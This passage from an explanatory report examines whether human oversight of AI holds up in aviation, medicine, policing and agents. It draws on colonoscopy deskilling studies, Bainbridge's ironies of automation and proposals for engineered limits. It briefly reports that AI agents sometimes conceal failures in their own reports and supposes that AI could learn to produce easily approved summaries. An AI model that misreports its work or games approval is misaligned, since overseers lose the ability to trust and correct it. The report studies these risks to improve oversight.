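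The objection applies to much of the safety regulation described here. A developer could meet the wording of Article 14 with a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without measuring how many errors people catch. EASA's approach to software tools used by aviation organisations has a similar weakness. In its September paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified", but a person who has seen the tool's answer may not be an independent check, as the mammography experiments showed.

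Regulators can argue that no single pass mark would suit every job. Missing 5% of cases might be acceptable for routine delays but not for aircraft short of fuel, and the same controller will perform differently on a quiet night and in a storm. EASA therefore asks open questions, such as whether the human role is realistic and how the organisation will detect misuse after deployment. Applicants can choose evidence that suits their system, and the regulator can reject it.

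This is a good argument against a universal number, but a regulator could still require a test. It could ask each applicant to state how many of the AI's errors operators will catch, and how quickly, and then to demonstrate that they do. UK nuclear licensees already have to justify their reliance on operators, and US developers of radiology software already test how readers perform with it.

Work on how to assess compliance may provide more detail about what the rules require. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to break the AI Act's duties into parts that assessors can test, verify or document. The choice of method is crucial for human oversight, because only a test can show whether a documented warning about automation bias helps operators catch more errors.

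| Sector and status | Evidence on operators | Duties after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| European aviation, in force | Cockpit design that helps crews manage errors; safety assessments of air traffic changes that include people | Safety management and incident reporting |
| European aviation, proposals and guidance | Suitable explanations, clear task allocation and user testing, with no set miss rate | Recording of interactions and continuous safety assessment |
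| EU AI Act, high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the AI, and stay aware of automation bias | Monitoring by developers and users, and reporting of serious incidents |
| Cars under UN Regulation 171, binding for approval | Driver monitoring, escalating warnings and protection against misuse | Reporting of safety-critical events |
| US cars with partial automation | No federal driver-monitoring standard; the NTSB recommends one | Crash reporting is compulsory; the NTSB recommends automatic notification and better records |
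| US medical devices, law and guidance | Usability tests of critical tasks; proof of better reader performance for some radiology software | Reporting of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| UK nuclear sites, licence conditions and guidance | Analysis showing that operators can do what the safety case assumes | Incident reporting, control of changes and periodic safety reviews |

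## Does human oversight last as skills fade and AI improves?

A safety case that relies on an operator's skill has to show that the skill will last. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes operators' skills. She wrote mainly about process plants, but her argument applies to anyone who supervises a machine and steps in when it fails.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly monitoring and taking over. An operator who is out of practice tends to overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the process is reacting to the fault or to the correction. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge that people keep only by using it. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get it. Automation removes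 the daily work that kept up these abilities, yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

The loss of skill may not show for years. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills later operators would never acquire.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

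### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Bainbridge gave no figures for how fast skills fade. The best-known attempt to measure this among people who use modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

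*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the roughly three months before and after the change, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

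| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

If AI caused the fall, trials that compare days with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. In these centres, such a comparison would show a gain of 2.9 points with AI, although both rates were lower than before AI was introduced. A hospital therefore needs to measure its doctors' performance before it installs the AI.

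### Loss of skill or change of habit?

The doctors were also much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

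The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and a few doctors had a large effect on the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their original rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are so rare that the study could have missed a real decline.

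A change of habit could still harm patients. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly when there are none.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors focus less on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

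### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
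|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. This is somewhat reassuring, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The results also would not have shown a decline limited to smaller growths.

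Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade when the AI is gone. A Japanese study provides some evidence against this. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others did not change significantly. But the doctors also gained three years of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

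Neither later study reproduced the decline seen in Poland, and none of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI. It is therefore possible but unproven that exposure to AI reduces doctors' skill in colonoscopy.

They also provide little information about people who learn the job with AI from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never develops a skill because the AI does the thinking that would have built it, and "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns the AI's mistakes. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

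A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if its AI is always available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection rates regardless of the doctor's skill. But a hospital that accepted this loss could not claim in its safety case that doctors would catch what the AI misses or work equally well when the AI stops.

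### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduling periods with the AI off and auditing performance separately with and without it.

The Polish results suggest that switching the AI off for some examinations may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. After the AI was introduced, doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. The unaided examinations gave them practice but not necessarily feedback, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually does not find out. A hospital could record these examinations, run the AI on the recordings afterwards and show doctors what they might have missed. None of these studies tested that approach.

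Simulators can give operators feedback and let them practise for rare emergencies, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular faults. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

An organisation also needs a way to tell whether practice is working. A hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 825 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. It could detect such a fall across a department, but rarely in one doctor. Recordings with known adenomas would allow a more precise test, because every doctor could examine the same cases.

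### What changes with general-purpose AI and agents

When a colonoscopy AI marks a spot, a doctor can look at it and judge it directly. General-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks from a user's written instructions, may instead produce a ten-page analysis. An AI agent carries out a series of steps, choosing its own actions along the way.

The operator of such a system has more to check in less time. If an agent takes 200 actions in ten minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes. The errors are also harder to recognise, because a false statement in fluent prose looks much like a true one, and the output doesn't show what was left out.

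As the AI improves, operators get less practice at recognising its errors. An operator who reviews 50 outputs a day from an AI that errs once in 1,000 will encounter about one error every 20 working days. If the AI is very accurate, the operator may also introduce more errors than they correct, as the break-even condition shows. For some tasks, the operator may be unable to judge the result without help, because the AI is better at the task or has used more data than a person can read.

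*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. An agent's own report is an unreliable substitute for checking its work, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

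Weak oversight could then affect the AI. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it, the AI may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not measured it. Much of their evidence on recent AI comes from programmers, writers and users' own reports, so it does not show how quickly a pilot or clinician would lose the ability to supervise an agent.

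They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives the user documents to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow the plan while the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection, using policing as its example. With a narrow AI, such as one that estimates whether two photographs show the same face, the person and the AI do different jobs. The AI produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer, who knows more about the case, decides what the score means.

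When general-purpose AI takes over an officer's analysis, the officer has to read the original file to find out whether a summary has left out something important. An officer who already knows the correct analysis has little use for the AI's version, and any other officer must repeat the work to verify it. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can get the full productivity gain only by relaxing oversight.

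Suppose a police officer needs 60 minutes to read a file and write a summary. An AI drafts one in a minute, and checking it properly against the file takes the officer 45. The force then saves 14 minutes, or 50 if the officer spends only nine minutes checking. If the force plans its staffing around the larger saving, officers won't have time to check properly.

The AI's explanation may not make checking faster, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Restricting checks to high-stakes uses is also difficult, because a routine incident summary, for example, becomes high-stakes when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools wherever practical and pausing operational police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular tasks.

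Their argument is strongest when the likely error is an omission or a poor judgement, and weaker when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Twelve aircraft can land in about 479 million orders, but checking whether a proposed order leaves any of them short of fuel takes only 12 comparisons. A controller or a simple program could make that check without repeating the search. The check would rule out a dangerous error, though it would not show that the order was the best one.

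Relins and Birks also treat every tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. This classification is too broad for safety assurance. If a cockpit assistant can only retrieve approved checklists, its developer can list the emergencies, define the correct checklist for each and measure the error rate. The underlying model can do much more, but the assistant's design can prevent pilots from using it for anything else.

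### Redesigning the operator's job

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' diagnosis but want to redesign oversight. Several of their proposals reduce the number of decisions that need a person's attention. An agent could work freely within set limits, stop before any action with serious consequences, and present related changes together. If only six of the agent's 200 actions are irreversible, a person could review them all in 18 minutes, at three minutes each. This protection depends on the system identifying all six, because nobody will review an irreversible action that it classifies as routine.

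Other proposals protect the person's ability to judge. Operators would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. Employers would drop targets that reward fast approval and would not let people approve outputs they benefit from. They could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that stay the same while the agent's work becomes more complex.

An organisation could plant errors to test whether people are still checking the AI's work. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The organisation can reduce this loss of trust by telling operators afterwards which errors were tests.

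Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that close monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking more carefully, for example by leaving a page open longer. Their proposals draw on separate lines of research, and they do not report a trial of all the proposals together.

### Does AI help share the AI's blind spots?

A second AI could read the long output and direct the operator to likely errors. This would answer Relins and Birks' objection about time, but only if the second AI detects the first AI's errors. Shi and colleagues' comparison of human and AI mistakes, discussed earlier, provides some evidence on whether it would.

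On the questions held back for testing, Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong 25.1% of the time. An unaided person and one of the models were both wrong about 21% to 22% of the time. A second model can therefore correct some of the first one's errors, but an unaided person could correct more.

People lost some of this advantage when an AI helped them. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one in only 11% of cases on a test about deceptive AI behaviour and 16% on a test about values.

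Gemini helped people by dividing questions into parts, and it was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to them. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People were again mostly reviewing the AI's work, the problem the method was meant to solve.

Both methods of AI help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the lists of candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a fact-checking test. The participants were online workers rather than experts, and their help came from the same model whose errors the researchers counted. The experiment therefore shows how an AI can pass on its own blind spots, but it did not test whether help from a different model would do the same.

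A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the helper different evidence. For the landing-sequence assistant, a second language model that reads the same flight data may repeat a mistake in those data. A program that uses the pilots' latest fuel reports could expose the mistake. The test should use cases that the main AI gets wrong and compare how many errors operators correct with and without the helper.

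### Moving the safety burden to engineered limits

If operators cannot keep the necessary skills, a designer can stop relying on them to handle the most dangerous failures. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one, they should not build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 raises a similar possibility by letting an independent technical system monitor the AI.

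The operator can remain as an extra protection that the safety case does not count, so the argument for safety does not weaken as the operator's skills fade. The argument depends instead on the designers, and Bainbridge pointed out that their errors can also be a major source of operating problems.

A less radical version keeps people in charge. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, propose that aviation organisations set formal limits on AI functions, track how often staff override the AI and manage skill loss as a known hazard. Their proposal is conceptual, so it gives no evidence of how much safer it would make an airline.

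Before relying on an engineered limit, a developer would first have to show that it stops enough errors. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 recommendations, and no more than one error in 100,000 recommendations may reach the aircraft. The limit then has to stop at least 99% of the errors. Blocking all 300 errors in a test would support that claim with 95% confidence, provided the errors were independent and typical of those in service. Three hundred versions of the same fuel error would not be enough, because a program that blocks one will probably block them all and could still miss a different kind of error every time.

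The developer also has to show what happens after the limit takes effect. A factory can often shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to remain under control, so blocking a bad instruction is useful only if a safe alternative exists. The failure must also be easy to see. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

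The most useful evidence would come from having the program record what its limits would have blocked, without intervening, while operators continue to do the job. If controllers corrected 40 dangerous sequences in a year and the program would have blocked 38 of them, investigators could examine the other two and decide whether another limit would have stopped them. They would also count the dangerous errors controllers introduced that the program would have prevented.

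Even a year of such data might not include the events where people are most valuable. In the incident analysis NASA researchers cited, pilots handled equipment failures for which they had no written procedure. Before removing the operator from the safety argument, a developer would need to recreate such failures, including some the designers of the limits had not seen, and show that the automation could land the aircraft safely without human help.
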